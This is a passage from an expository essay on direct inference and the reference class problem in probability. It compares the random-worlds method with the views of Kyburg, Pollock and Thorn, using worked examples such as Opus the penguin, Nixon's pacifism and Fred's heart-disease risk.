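- The knowledge base implies that the individual belongs to the class.
- Every other class for which the knowledge base gives a share with the property either contains the whole class or has no member in common with it. Birds and animals include all the penguins, and sparrows and fish include none.
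- The predicates and names that define the property occur only in these statistics, and there only as the property whose share the statistic gives.
- The individual's name does not occur in the definition of the property.

If the knowledge base implies that the share lies between α and β, then the degree of belief also lies between α and β, provided it exists. The knowledge base can contain any number of other facts about Opus, as long as they don't mention swimming.

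The proof of the first theorem changed which individual the name denotes and kept everything else fixed. That doesn't work here, because "Opus" can only denote a black penguin with a large nose, and we don't know how many of those swim. The new proof keeps the name fixed and changes which penguins swim. If a world has ten penguins and nine of them swim, the proof groups it with all the worlds that differ from it only in which nine swim. The group has ten worlds, one for each penguin that could be the non-swimmer.

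All ten worlds fit the knowledge base. Each has the same number of swimming birds, because every penguin is a bird, and the same number of swimming sparrows, because no sparrow has changed. Nothing else the agent knows is about swimming. Whichever penguin Opus is, it swims in nine of the ten worlds. The same reasoning applies to every other group, with that group's own numbers, so the fraction of worlds in which Opus swims, averaged over all groups, lies in the permitted range.

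This proof requires a stronger assumption about the prior than the first. The first theorem holds for any prior that gives equal weight to worlds differing only in whom a name denotes. The second requires a prior that gives equal weight to worlds that differ in which penguins swim while their colors and noses stay fixed. An agent could treat all individuals alike and still suspect, before seeing any evidence, that black penguins swim better than others. That agent would accept 0.9 for an arbitrary penguin but not for Opus. The uniform prior rules out this suspicion, so the agent has not learned that color is irrelevant; the method assumes it.

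### Eric's fever and height

Suppose a doctor knows that about 80% of jaundiced patients have hepatitis, and that Eric is tall and has both jaundice and a fever. The degree of belief that Eric has hepatitis is 0.8, and his height and fever are ignored. If the doctor also knows that almost all patients with jaundice and fever have hepatitis, the fever is taken into account and the degree of belief is 1, but his height is still ignored.

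The theorem doesn't cover the case where the doctor has both statistics and knows that Eric is tall and jaundiced, but hasn't taken his temperature. The class of jaundiced patients with a fever lies inside the class of jaundiced patients, which violates the second condition. The degree of belief is still 0.8. "Tall" occurs nowhere else in the knowledge base, so the earlier result about bodies of knowledge that share only a name applies, and learning that Eric is tall doesn't change the conclusion about hepatitis.

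The third condition excludes cases in which the extra fact is relevant. One of the doctor's rules of thumb was "patients with hepatitis typically have a fever". In this rule hepatitis describes the class, not the property, so the theorem does not apply. Suppose the doctor has only this rule and the 80% figure, and Eric has a fever. Of every 100 jaundiced patients, 80 have hepatitis, and practically all of those have a fever. The doctor knows nothing about fever among the other 20, so maximum entropy assigns a fever to half of them. About 90 jaundiced patients then have a fever, and 80 of them have hepatitis, so the degree of belief that Eric has hepatitis rises to 80/90, or about 0.89.

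Systems for default reasoning had great difficulty with this kind of irrelevance. Suppose that birds typically fly and are typically warm-blooded, and that penguins typically don't fly. We want to conclude that Tweety the penguin is warm-blooded. Rational Monotonicity would let us keep the conclusions we drew from "Tweety is a bird" when we learn "Tweety is a penguin", unless the system already concludes that a bird is not a penguin. Many systems do conclude that, because penguins are atypical birds. Not flying then stops penguins from inheriting the other typical traits of birds. In some systems, even the default that yellow things are easy to see doesn't apply to a yellow penguin, which researchers call the *drowning problem*. Theorem 5.16 covers both cases. "Warm-blooded" occurs in a single statistic, which is about birds, and Tweety is a bird, so we can ignore the fact that penguins don't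 fly, like Opus's nose.

### Why the theorem covers only one individual

The first theorem also applies to pairs, such as an elephant and a zookeeper, but the second, Theorem 5.16, does not. Suppose a doctor knows only that in about 20% of all ordered pairs of patients, the first has hepatitis and the second does not. The degree of belief that Tom has hepatitis and Eric does not is then 0.2. If the doctor learns that Tom and Eric are the same man, registered twice, the degree of belief has to drop to 0. A version of Theorem 5.16 for pairs would make this discovery irrelevant and leave the degree of belief at 0.2.

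The proof fails because one can't freely reassign this property among the pairs. Whether a pair has it depends on its two members, and a pair consisting of the same patient twice can never have it. Bacchus and colleagues add that the same problem arises in more complicated examples without identity statements.

### Why the narrower class takes precedence

Opus belongs to the class of birds, 5% of which swim, and to the class of penguins, 90% of which do. Reichenbach's rule is to prefer the narrower class. Random worlds has no such rule, and both statistics restrict the worlds. In every world that fits them, about 90% of penguins swim, and Opus is a penguin, so the degree of belief that he swims is about 0.9. The figure for birds implies that penguins make up at most 0.05/0.9, or about 5.6%, of all birds, but it doesn't change the degree of belief about Opus. Kyburg defended the preference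 for the narrower class in a similar way. Learning that an individual belongs to that class leaves only a subset of the models, and in that subset the proportion in which the conclusion is true lies within the class's interval.

The requirement to use all our evidence does not by itself justify preferring the narrower class, though Pollock called the preference a kind of total evidence requirement. Thorn points out in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes* that conditioning on everything we know gives the narrower class's figure only if the prior is of the right sort. Thorn offers a justification based on accuracy, which does not need a prior over worlds.

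Suppose there are 100 birds, of which 20 are penguins. Eighteen of the penguins swim, as do eight of the other birds, so 26% of all birds swim. Someone states a degree of belief that each bird swims. The penalty for each bird is the square of the difference between that number and the truth, which is 1 if the bird swims and 0 if it doesn't. Stating 0.26 for every bird gives a total penalty of 26 × 0.74² + 74 × 0.26² = 19.24. Stating 0.9 for each penguin and 0.1 for each of the others gives 18 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.9² = 1.8 for the penguins and 72 × 0.1² + 8 × 0.9² = 7.2 for the rest. The total is 9, the lowest possible using one number for penguins and one for the other birds.

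Thorn proves that the same holds for every "proper" way of scoring, meaning one under which people expect their best score from stating their real degree of belief. The proof assumes that people give the same number to individuals they can't tell apart, which excludes lucky guessing, and that they are scored on every member of the class or on a member drawn at random.

Both the scoring rule and the focus on whole classes are open to question. If the penalty is the distance rather than its square, the best number for the penguins is 1, which has a total penalty of 2, whereas 0.9 has a total penalty of 18 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.6. Thorn concedes that this rule has some initial plausibility. And for someone who will only ever make a judgment about Opus, the argument justifies 0.9 only if Opus is as likely to be any one penguin as any other, which is the assumption the random-worlds method makes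 about names.

### Artificial classes

If narrower classes take precedence, the artificial class made up of Eric and all jaundiced patients without hepatitis should override the class of jaundiced patients. The first theorem never applies to this artificial class, because its description contains Eric's name. But a doctor could still add the class's statistic to the knowledge base, so one has to show that this does no harm.

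Suppose there are 100 jaundiced patients, 80 of whom have hepatitis. If Eric is one of the 20 without it, the artificial class has 20 members and none of them has hepatitis. If he is one of the 80, the class has 21 members, one of whom has hepatitis, or 4.8%. The statement "at most 5% of this class have hepatitis" is therefore already true in every world that fits the doctor's knowledge, so adding it rules out no worlds and the degree of belief that Eric has hepatitis stays at 0.8.

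With more patients, one can replace the 5% with any smaller figure, and the statement will be true in almost all worlds. Bacchus and colleagues conclude that the statistic is uninformative, and apply the rule that adding a statement with degree of belief 1 changes nothing. An exact figure would be informative, because a doctor who learned that precisely one in 21 members has hepatitis would know that Eric has it.

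Kyburg and Pollock banned such classes in different ways, but both excluded classes formed with "or". Kyburg noticed that this didn't completely remove the problem. Thorn objects that both rely on "projectable" properties, roughly those from which one can generalize, but give no criterion for them. According to Thorn, this makes the ban an ad hoc answer to counterexamples.

Thorn adapts one of the counterexamples, Herman the sea tortoise, from Pollock. At least 90% of birds can fly, and there are at least ten times as many birds as sea tortoises. So at least 9/11, or about 82%, of the creatures that are birds or sea tortoises can fly. Herman is such a creature, but nobody should conclude that he can probably fly.

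Classes formed with "or" are sometimes needed, though. Tay-Sachs disease, a hereditary illness, occurs in two populations, Jews of eastern European descent and French Canadians from a certain region. Bacchus and colleagues assume, in their example, that 2% of babies in the two populations combined have the disease, with no separate figures. If Eric is a baby from the first population, the sensible degree of belief that he has it is 0.02, but a ban on such classes would rule out the only available statistic.

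Random worlds gives 0.02 for Eric by Theorem 5.16, which treats the combined class like any other. It doesn't give 82% for Herman, because the agent also has a figure for birds alone. The class of birds neither contains the combined class nor is disjoint from it, so the theorem does not apply to the combined class. All the known fliers are birds, and nothing restricts the share of fliers among sea tortoises, so counting worlds gives 0.5. That is still far too high given what people know about tortoises, but the agent in this example knows nothing about them. The two cases differ in what else the agent knows, which a ban on a form of words can't take into account.

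Artificial properties cause similar trouble. In Thorn's example, over 90% of Mondays are workdays. It follows that over 90% are either workdays or Aristotle's birthday. If the agent knows that next Monday is a holiday, direct inference from the second statistic would make it very probable that next Monday is Aristotle's birthday. Theorem 5.16 doesn't permit this inference, because "workday" occurs both in the statistic and in what the agent knows about next Monday.

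### Narrow classes with vague statistics

Preferring the narrower class gives a bad result when its statistic is vague. For example, if between 70% and 80% of birds chirp, between 0% and 99% of magpies do, and Tweety is a magpie, the magpie figure gives almost no guidance on whether Tweety chirps.

Bacchus and colleagues prove a theorem for an individual in the smallest of a chain of classes, each containing the one before (Theorem 5.23). The knowledge base gives an interval for the share of each class that has the property, and one of the intervals lies strictly inside all the others. The smallest class must make up a non-vanishing share of the population, and the property must not appear elsewhere in the knowledge base. The degree of belief then lies in the tightest interval, whichever class it belongs to. For Tweety that interval is 0.7 to 0.8, and the method's tendency towards one half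 makes the degree of belief 0.7.

The proof starts by leaving out the magpie statistic. Suppose there are 1,000 birds, of which 700 chirp and 100 are magpies. Counting worlds treats every choice of the 700 chirping birds as equally likely, so the magpies are like a random sample of 100 birds. The average share of chirpers in such a sample is 0.7, with a standard deviation of about 0.04. With 100,000 birds and 10,000 magpies, the standard deviation is about 0.004. In almost all large worlds, then, about 70% of magpies chirp. The statement that between 0% and 99% of magpies chirp is true in all these worlds, so adding it back changes nothing, as with the artificial statistic.

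Kyburg reached the same range by his strength rule. In Loui's summary, the narrower class is better unless its interval contains the interval of the other. Kyburg does not combine overlapping intervals. If 70–80% of birds and 75–90% of magpies chirp, the answer is 75–90%, not the overlap of 75–80%. Kyburg and Choh Man Teng kept the rule in a 2001 version of the theory. They first let narrower classes eliminate broader ones with conflicting intervals, then choose the most precise remaining interval. If 30–40% of crows and their relatives chirp, this group eliminates birds in general, and its interval is then chosen over the vaguer one for magpies.

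A vague statistic can allow the broader figure and still be a sign that the narrower class is different, which undermines the appeal of the strength rule. Thorn shows this with an example adapted from an earlier paper by Stone. Across all the urns made by the ACME company, 51% of the balls are red. One of these urns holds 100 balls, and under a strange light that reveals only whether a ball is white, we count 49 white ones, so at most 51 are red. Kyburg's rule still gives a probability of 0.51 that a ball from this urn is red, since the interval from 0 to 0.51 contains 0.51. But the urn can't hold more than 51 red balls and may well hold fewer, so the probability should be lower.

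Counting worlds does lower the degree of belief. If the company's stock is very large, the number of red balls in an arbitrary urn of 100 follows a binomial distribution with an average of 51. The upper limit rules out the cases above 51, which reduces the average to about 47, so this limit alone lowers the degree of belief to about 0.47. Theorem 5.23 does not apply, partly because 100 balls are a vanishing share of a growing population. In a class that grows with the population, the share of red balls would cluster so tightly around 0.51 that the upper limit would make no difference.

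The strength rule can also make the answer jump. Suppose a study of 40 magpies finds that 20 of them chirp, which gives an interval of roughly 35–65%. If 36% of all birds chirp, the rule gives 0.36. If 34% do, the intervals conflict, and the rule allows anything from 0.35 to 0.65. The random-worlds answer moves only from 0.36 to 0.35, because the method sets the magpies' share to the permitted value nearest to that of the other birds. But neither method uses the fact that half of the sampled magpies chirped.

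Instead of choosing between the two classes, Thorn estimates the share in the narrower one. On this view, direct inference should use the *expected frequency*, which is the average of the possible shares weighted by their probabilities. For example, Company B has 100 soldiers, 25 of whom are non-commissioned officers (NCOs). Bill belongs to its command unit of ten, in which either 20% or 30% are NCOs. To weight these two possibilities, Thorn considers all the ten-member subsets of the company with either two or three NCOs, and applies direct inference to the command unit as one of those subsets.

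There are 300 ways to choose two of the 25 NCOs and about 16.9 billion ways to choose eight of the other 75 soldiers, so about 5.06 trillion subsets have two NCOs. By the same calculation, about 4.57 trillion have three. The weights are about 0.526 and 0.474, and the expected frequency is 0.526 × 0.2 + 0.474 × 0.3, or about 0.247. Thorn gives 0.515, 0.485 and 0.2485, which looks like an arithmetic error. If nothing is known about the command unit, the expected frequency equals the company's 25%.

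Random worlds gives exactly the same result for a company of this size. If we fix the ten members of the unit and count the ways to distribute 25 NCOs over the company, the ratio of the two possibilities is again 1.109 to 1. Any objection to Thorn's weights here therefore applies to random worlds too. The weights do behave strangely. If the two possible shares are 20% and 40%, the expected frequency is 0.267. Raising the higher share from 40% to 60% lowers the expected frequency to 0.216, because so few subsets have six NCOs that this possibility gets very little weight.

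This would be reasonable if the command unit were an arbitrary group of ten soldiers, but it isn't. In Thorn's story, the percentage depends on whether the company is artillery or infantry, so the natural weights are the shares of artillery and infantry companies, not the number of ways to pick ten soldiers.

People usually name a class because its members are alike in some way. Suppose that in each bird species either all birds chirp or none do, and that 70% of birds belong to chirping species. Someone who knows this and learns that at most 99% of magpies chirp should conclude that no magpies do, so their degree of belief that Tweety, a magpie, chirps should fall from 0.7 to 0. Random worlds can take this into account if the knowledge base says that species are uniform in this way. Otherwise, the method assigns degree of belief 1 to the claim that about 70% of magpies chirp. That is far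 too confident a claim about an actual species, even if 0.7 is a reasonable degree of belief that Tweety chirps.

Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, gives another test. An individual belongs to a class with a share between 0 and 0.6, which lies within a broader class with a share between 0.6 and 1. If both direct inferences stood, the probability would have to be exactly 0.6. Thorn finds this implausible, so the narrower class should defeat the broader one even though the two conclusions are consistent. Random worlds does give 0.6, because the narrower statistic alone would give 0.5 and the broader one raises this as far as the narrower one permits. This counts against the method for anyone who shares Thorn's intuition. Thorn considers it still difficult to say in general when a vague statistic should defeat a broader one.

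### Moody magpies

A class can also be too narrow because we don't know whether the individual belongs to it. Suppose that about 90% of birds chirp, that about 20% of moody magpies do, and that we have no figure for magpies in general. Tweety is a magpie whose mood is unknown. The older theories use only classes to which the individual is known to belong, so they ignore the moody magpies and give a probability of 0.9 that Tweety chirps. Random worlds gives about 0.83. That figure comes from a maximum-entropy calculation, since Bacchus and colleagues report only that the value is below 0.9.

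Birds fall into four groups, according to whether they are magpies and whether they are moody. Only the moody magpies have a figure of their own, so the other three groups end up with equal sizes and equal shares of chirpers. If moody magpies are a share s of all birds, the others must chirp at a rate of (0.9 − 0.2s)/(1 − s) to keep the overall figure at 90%. The entropy is

h(s) + (1 − s) × ln 3 + s × h(0.2) + (1 − s) × h((0.9 − 0.2s)/(1 − s)),

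where h(u) is again the entropy of the shares u and 1 − u. Its maximum is at s ≈ 0.054, and the other birds then chirp at a rate of 0.94. Each of the other three groups is a share of (1 − 0.054)/3 ≈ 0.315, so moody magpies are 0.054/(0.054 + 0.315), or about 15%, of all magpies. Tweety's chance of chirping is 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.85 × 0.94 ≈ 0.83.

In the hepatitis example, the figure for patients with jaundice and fever did not change Eric's 0.8 because there was also a figure for jaundiced patients as a whole. There is no such figure for magpies as a whole, so the silence of moody magpies has to be offset by more chirping across all birds, and most of that extra chirping comes from birds that aren't magpies.

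The example comes from Goodwin, whose argument Bacchus and colleagues endorse. Tweety may be moody, and for all the agent knows most magpies are. Ignoring the second statistic amounts to assuming that magpies generally aren't moody, and nothing supports that assumption. If a share m of magpies are moody, then for 90% of all magpies to chirp, the share of the other magpies that chirp must be (0.9 − 0.2m)/(1 − m). This is at most 1 only if m is at most 1/8. So 90% of magpies can chirp only if at least seven out of eight are not moody, and if any are moody, the share of the others that chirp must be higher than the share for birds in general.

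The case against 0.83 is that the agent doesn't know what share of magpies are moody either. The 15% comes entirely from the entropy calculation. If half of all magpies were moody, the answer could be at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6, and if hardly any were, it would be close to 0.9. The share is also likely to be small, since people tend to collect statistics on subclasses because they are unusual. A list of facts about magpies might well include figures for moody, sick and caged ones but none for ordinary ones. Each such figure would lower the degree of belief, even if these birds were all rare.

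Goodwin's argument therefore shows that 0.9 needs support more convincingly than it supports 0.83. The doubt affects percentages much more than defaults. If birds typically chirp and moody magpies typically don't, moody magpies must be a vanishing share of birds. Magpies as a whole need not be a vanishing share, so almost all of them chirp, and the degree of belief that Tweety chirps is 1.

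## What happens when two reference classes disagree?

Richard Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican. Suppose we know the share of pacifists among Quakers and among Republicans, but not among people who are both. Neither class contains the other, so preferring the narrower class doesn't tell us how strongly to believe that Nixon was a pacifist. Reichenbach held that we can then only collect more data, and Thorn reports that this is still the common view. Bacchus and colleagues object that a doctor or a voter has to act anyway, and that conflicting evidence is no reason to give up. The random-worlds method needs no extra rule here, because both statistics rule out some worlds and we can count the ones that remain.

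### Counting worlds for Nixon

The count is simplest if Nixon is the only Quaker Republican. Suppose there are ten Quakers and ten Republicans, with eight pacifists in each group. We fix who belongs to each class and which individual is Nixon, and vary only who the pacifists are.

If Nixon is a pacifist, seven of the other nine Quakers must be pacifists, and there are 36 ways to choose them. The same holds for the Republicans, so there are 36 × 36 = 1,296 such worlds. If Nixon is not a pacifist, eight of the other nine Quakers must be, and the same holds for the Republicans, so there are only 9 × 9 = 81 such worlds. Nixon is therefore a pacifist in 1,296 of the 1,377 worlds, or 94%.

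To get the general formula, let there be n Quakers, r of them pacifists. The number of ways to choose r − 1 pacifists from the other n − 1 Quakers, divided by the number of ways to choose r, is r/(n − r). In the example it is 36/9 = 8/2 = 4. If α is the share of Quakers who are pacifists, this ratio is α/(1 − α), the odds of finding a pacifist among them. The Republicans contribute the odds β/(1 − β) in the same way. Because Nixon is the only person in both classes, any choice of Quaker pacifists can go with any choice of Republican pacifists, so the odds multiply:

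α/(1 − α) × β/(1 − β).

Turning the odds back into a probability gives

αβ / (αβ + (1 − α)(1 − β)).

The answer does not depend on the sizes of the classes. It would be the same with ten Quakers and a million Republicans, though one might expect the larger class to count for more.

Theorem 5.26 of Bacchus and colleagues states this for any number of classes. The theorem applies when an individual c belongs to all the classes, any two classes have only c in common, and the agent knows the approximate share of each class that has the property P. The definitions of the classes may not mention P or c. The degree of belief that c has P is then the product of the shares, divided by the sum of that product and the product of the shares that lack P. The shares may not include both a 0 and a 1, since the formula would then be 0/0. Bacchus and colleagues add that the classes can have more than one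 individual in common, as long as the overlap is a negligible part of each class.

| Quakers who are pacifists | Republicans who are pacifists | Degree of belief that Nixon is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.94 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 |

Two proportions above one half reinforce each other. If one is above one half and the other below, the resulting degree of belief lies between them. A proportion of exactly one half has no effect on the result.

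The formula was already known as a case of Dempster's rule of combination, which Glenn Shafer made the centre of a theory of evidence in 1976. The rule is meant for independent pieces of evidence, and Bacchus and colleagues suggest that the Quaker and Republican figures count as independent because they come from almost entirely different people. The random-worlds method yields the formula without assuming that evidence should combine this way.

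### Two conflicting defaults

Now suppose we are told, instead of percentages, that Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically are not. The shares of pacifists in the two groups are then approximately 1 and approximately 0, the combination the theorem excludes.

The degree of belief that Nixon is a pacifist depends on the tolerances. If up to τ₁ of Quakers and up to τ₂ of Republicans can be exceptions to their rule, almost all worlds have close to the maximum number of exceptions. The odds that he is a pacifist are then (1 − τ₁)/τ₁ × τ₂/(1 − τ₂), which is close to τ₂/τ₁ when both tolerances are small. With τ₁ = 0.001 and τ₂ = 0.01, the degree of belief is 0.91. It tends to 1 if τ₁ shrinks much faster than τ₂, to 0 if τ₂ shrinks much faster, and to 1/2 if they are equal. Other values are possible, such as 2/3 if τ₂ is always twice τ₁. The method therefore gives no degree of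 belief to an agent who knows nothing about the tolerances.

In Reiter's default logic, by contrast, one applies defaults until no more can apply, and the resulting set of conclusions is called an extension. Starting with the rule about Quakers gives an extension in which Nixon is a pacifist, and starting with the rule about Republicans gives one in which he is not. Bacchus and colleagues think the two extensions and the missing limit both arise because the agent doesn't know which default is stronger. They see an advantage in random worlds because one can state exactly what information would resolve the conflict. If the defaults are equally strong, the agent can use the same sign ≈₁ for both, and the degree of belief is 1/2. They also mention that one could extend the language to rank the tolerances.

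If only one of the two statements is a default, the default determines the degree of belief. If Quakers are typically pacifists and 10% of Republicans are, the degree of belief that a Quaker Republican is a pacifist is 1, and it stays 1 if the Republican figure is 0.1%. This is a good reason to be careful with "typically", because if the rule about Quakers really meant 99%, a Republican figure of 0.1% would give odds of 99 × 1/999, or a degree of belief of about 0.09.

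### How much do the classes overlap?

Bacchus and colleagues give another example in a footnote, in which Morgan is a Republican and a banker, and 20% of each group are pacifists. Kyburg's strength rule gives a probability of 0.2 that Morgan is a pacifist, since the two figures agree. Random worlds gives less than 0.2, because it treats the two figures as two pieces of evidence against Morgan's being a pacifist.

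How much less depends on the overlap. If Morgan is the only Republican banker, the formula gives 0.04/(0.04 + 0.64), or about 0.06. But there are plenty of Republican bankers, and the knowledge base in the footnote does not limit their number. The overlap is then one more unknown proportion, and we can find it by maximum entropy. My calculation gives these groups:

| | Share of population | Pacifists in the group |
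|---|---|---|
| Republican bankers | 24% | 13% |
| Other Republicans | 24% | 27% |
| Other bankers | 24% | 27% |
| Neither | 28% | 50% |

Half of all Republicans are bankers. Among these Republican bankers, 13% are pacifists, compared with 27% of other Republicans, which averages to the required 20%. The degree of belief that Morgan is a pacifist is therefore 0.13, about twice what it would be if the two classes shared only one member.

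At the other extreme, all Republicans are bankers and all bankers are Republicans. The two classes are then the same, and the degree of belief is 0.2. So Kyburg's rule gives the right answer when the two statistics are about the same people, and Theorem 5.26 gives the right answer when they are about different people. An agent who knows that most Republicans are bankers can add that to the knowledge base and will get a degree of belief close to 0.2.

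Going below 0.2 at all is harder to defend. Being a Republican or a banker is evidence against pacifism only if pacifism is more common among other people, and the agent has no figure for other people. The 50% in the last row of the table comes from the method. If only 5% of the whole population were pacifists, both groups would be unusually pacifist, and one would expect the probability that Morgan is a pacifist to be above 20%.

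### Fred and the base rate

One of the three problems for reference classes described at the start was the case of Fred, who has high cholesterol and smokes heavily. About heart disease, the figures are that 15% of people with high cholesterol and 9% of heavy smokers get it. Bacchus and colleagues use Fred to argue that reference-class theories too often fail to give a useful answer, and say that random worlds combines such figures in a reasonable way. They illustrate the combination with Nixon.

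For Fred the formula gives 0.15 × 0.09 / (0.15 × 0.09 + 0.85 × 0.91), or about 0.017, so learning that he smokes heavily would lower his estimated risk from 15% to under 2%. Leaving the overlap open, as for the Republican bankers, raises the figure only to 0.05. In that calculation, the rate of heart disease is 50% among people who neither smoke heavily nor have high cholesterol, and 26% in the population as a whole. Both of Fred's classes therefore have below-average risk, and belonging to both lowers his estimate further.

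The doctor has left out the base rate. Suppose there are 100 people with high cholesterol, 15 of whom get heart disease, and 100 heavy smokers, nine of whom do, and that Fred is the only person in both classes. If Fred gets heart disease, he is one of the 15 and also one of the nine, so there are 23 cases in the two classes together. If he doesn't, there are 24. The count behind Theorem 5.26 gives each world equal weight, whether it has 23 cases or 24. That would be right if a given person were as likely to get heart disease as not, so leaving out the base rate has the same effect as setting it to one half.

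Now suppose the doctor also knows that 5% of all people get heart disease, and that the two classes are a small part of the population. The total number of cases is then fixed, so if there are only 23 in the two classes, there must be one more among everyone else. About 19 people out of 20 there are healthy, so there are about 19 times as many ways to place the extra case as there are ways to do without it. The odds that Fred gets heart disease were 0.0175, and they become 0.0175 × 19 = 0.33, which is a probability of 0.25. Multiplying by 19 is the same as dividing by the base odds of 1/19, so the full rule is

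odds for Fred = (odds among people with high cholesterol × odds among heavy smokers) / base odds.

Dividing by the base odds makes sense even without the counting argument. Heart disease is uncommon, and both the 15% and the 9% already reflect this. Multiplying the two odds counts its rarity twice, and dividing by the base odds removes the duplicate. Equivalently, high cholesterol multiplies the base odds by 3.35 and heavy smoking multiplies them by 1.88, so both together multiply them by about 6.3.

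| Share of all people who get heart disease | Degree of belief that Fred does |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.46 |
| 5% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.14 |
| 20% | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.02 |

The same two statistics can therefore support almost any conclusion about Fred, depending on the base rate. The base rate of hepatitis made no difference when the doctor knew only that Eric had jaundice, but when two classes compete, the base rate matters more than the statistic for either class.

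The defence of random worlds is that a knowledge base must contain everything the agent knows, and every doctor knows that fewer than half of all people get heart disease. Adding that at most about 10% do would be enough. The method tends towards one half, so it would then put the share at 10% and the degree of belief that Fred gets heart disease at 0.14. This defence is fair, but a doctor who leaves the fact out gets an answer of 0.02 with no sign that anything is missing. When defaults conflict, the method returns no degree of belief, so the doctor can at least see that there is a problem.

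Theorem 5.26 also requires more of the prior than the theorems about a single class, which hold for any prior that treats individuals alike in the relevant way. The answer of 0.02 depends on the uniform prior. A different prior could treat all individuals alike and still give a world with 23 cases of heart disease 19 times the weight of one with 24. An agent with that prior who learned only the 15% and 9% figures would believe to degree 0.25 that Fred will get heart disease.

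### What the overlap does once the base rate is known

If the doctor assumes nothing about how the two classes overlap and knows the base rate, maximum entropy gives the rule above exactly, however large the classes are. This is because it makes smoking and high cholesterol independent both among people who get heart disease and among people who don't. Bacchus and colleagues note that Lokendra Shastri obtained a similar result in 1989, using maximum entropy and a known figure for the general population.

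Independence of this kind is a substantial assumption. If most heavy smokers have high cholesterol, the two statistics are largely about the same people, and the 0.25 figure comes from counting part of the evidence twice. If all of them do, Fred's probability is 9%, the figure for heavy smokers.

With small numbers, the base rate can even settle the matter completely. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses Renée Bolinger's version of a puzzle about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only ten paid. The attendees included ten Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout. The probability that he failed to pay seems to be 0.99, 0.1 or 0.33, depending on whether one treats him as an attendee, a Boy Scout or a Canadian, and the paper presents the case as one where the evidence doesn't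 settle which class to use. But nine Boy Scouts and two Canadians paid, and only ten people paid in total, so at least one payer must belong to both groups, and that can only be Alfred.

But if Alfred didn't pay, then the nine Scouts who paid and the two Canadians who paid are eleven different people, and only ten people paid. So Alfred paid in every world that fits the information. An agent who counts worlds gets the right answer without choosing a class, whereas each of the three classes gives a wrong impression of how uncertain it is that he paid.

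The same arithmetic can go badly wrong when the doctor doesn't know how large the classes are. Suppose the knowledge base contains Fred's two statistics and the 5% base rate, and says that Fred is the only heavy smoker with high cholesterol. By my calculation, the degree of belief that he gets heart disease is then 0.999. Maximum entropy makes 16% of the population people with high cholesterol and 28% heavy smokers, and these groups account for practically all the heart disease. If Fred is a case, one extra case has to fall among the people in neither group, and there are tens of thousands of times as many ways to arrange that. The claim that only one heavy smoker has high cholesterol is implausible, but it is the kind of simplification that makes Theorem 5.26 easy to apply. An agent who uses it along with a base rate should also state the sizes of the classes.

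### Kyburg's intervals

Bacchus and colleagues report that Kyburg's system gives Fred the interval [0, 1], which is uninformative. Pollock says that Kyburg handles such conflicts by using the interval between the two figures, which for Fred would be 0.09 to 0.15. They may be describing different versions of the theory, which Kyburg revised for decades.

The answer [0, 1] has some merit. The 15% and the 9% are compatible with any rate among people who both smoke and have high cholesterol, provided there are few enough of them, and the table of base rates shows how much a precise answer depends on what one adds to those two figures. Kyburg, in *Representing Knowledge and Evidence for Decision*, argues that single numbers are a poor way to represent uncertainty. Someone who sees "0.02" can't tell whether it came from a study of ten thousand patients like Fred or from an assumption about people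 who are nothing like him.

Yet Kyburg also requires, in *In Defence of Intervals*, that a representation of uncertainty should ordinarily rule out some actions, even for an agent who is quite uncertain. The interval [0, 1] fails this requirement because it rules out none. The narrower interval is not obviously a success either, because it excludes 0.25, the value that follows from a 5% base rate. Two risk factors should usually put Fred's probability above both figures, and an interval between the two figures excludes all such values.

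In 1994, *Computational Intelligence* published Kyburg's article "Believing on the Basis of the Evidence" and responses to it, including one in which Bacchus and colleagues discussed their differences with him. Kyburg's article is about what an agent should believe outright. Doyle (1994), in *Inference and Acceptance*, writes that in Kyburg's approach, whether an agent accepts a conclusion depends on how probable it is, given the evidence and what the agent already knows. According to Israel (1994), in *Commentary on Kyburg*, full belief had been central to Kyburg's view for nearly thirty years. The 1996 paper by Bacchus and colleagues refers readers to their response for more on what is wrong with reference classes.

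A wrong probability can be worse than none for an agent who accepts any claim whose probability reaches a threshold, say 0.95. With the interval [0, 1], the agent accepts nothing about Fred's heart. With the formula and no base rate, the probability that Fred stays free of heart disease is 0.98, so the agent accepts that he will. Including the base rate lowers the probability to 0.75, and the agent again accepts nothing.

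### Pollock's rule

Pollock at first thought that conflicting direct inferences simply defeat each other, leaving no conclusion. *Probable Probabilities* replaces this with a rule that always gives a number. If the figures for two classes are r and s, and the figure for a broader class containing both is a, the value to expect for their overlap is

Y(r, s : a) = rs(1 − a) / (a(1 − r − s) + rs).

This is equivalent to the odds rule. Converting the odds rule for Fred into a probability gives rs(1 − a) divided by rs(1 − a) + a(1 − r)(1 − s), and the denominator simplifies to a(1 − r − s) + rs.

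Pollock's justification is also close to the one for random worlds. He considers all the ways of choosing subsets with the known proportions from a large finite set. As the set grows, the proportion in the overlap gets close to Y(r, s : a) for almost all of these choices. Pollock then extends this result to infinite sets of physically possible objects and concludes that it is reasonable to expect the value Y unless we learn something that counts against it. Random worlds reaches the number by the same concentration of possibilities, but assigns it directly as a degree of belief about an individual.

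Pollock's example is Bernard, who has symptoms that indicate a rare disease with probability 0.6. Among people with those symptoms, 70% of those who test positive on one test have the disease, and so do 75% of those who test positive on a second, seemingly unrelated test. Bernard tests positive on both. Pollock gives the probability that Bernard has the disease as 0.875, but the formula gives 0.525 × 0.4 / 0.255, or about 0.82. The formula would give 0.875 with a base rate of one half, an assumption Pollock goes on to criticize.

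The criticism uses the example of a disease that 10% of people have. A positive result on either of two tests alone gives a 0.4 probability of having the disease. Two positive results should make the disease more likely than one, and the rule gives 0.8. Replacing the 10% with one half, which Pollock notes makes the rule equivalent to Dempster's rule, gives 0.3, so the second positive result lowers the probability of disease.

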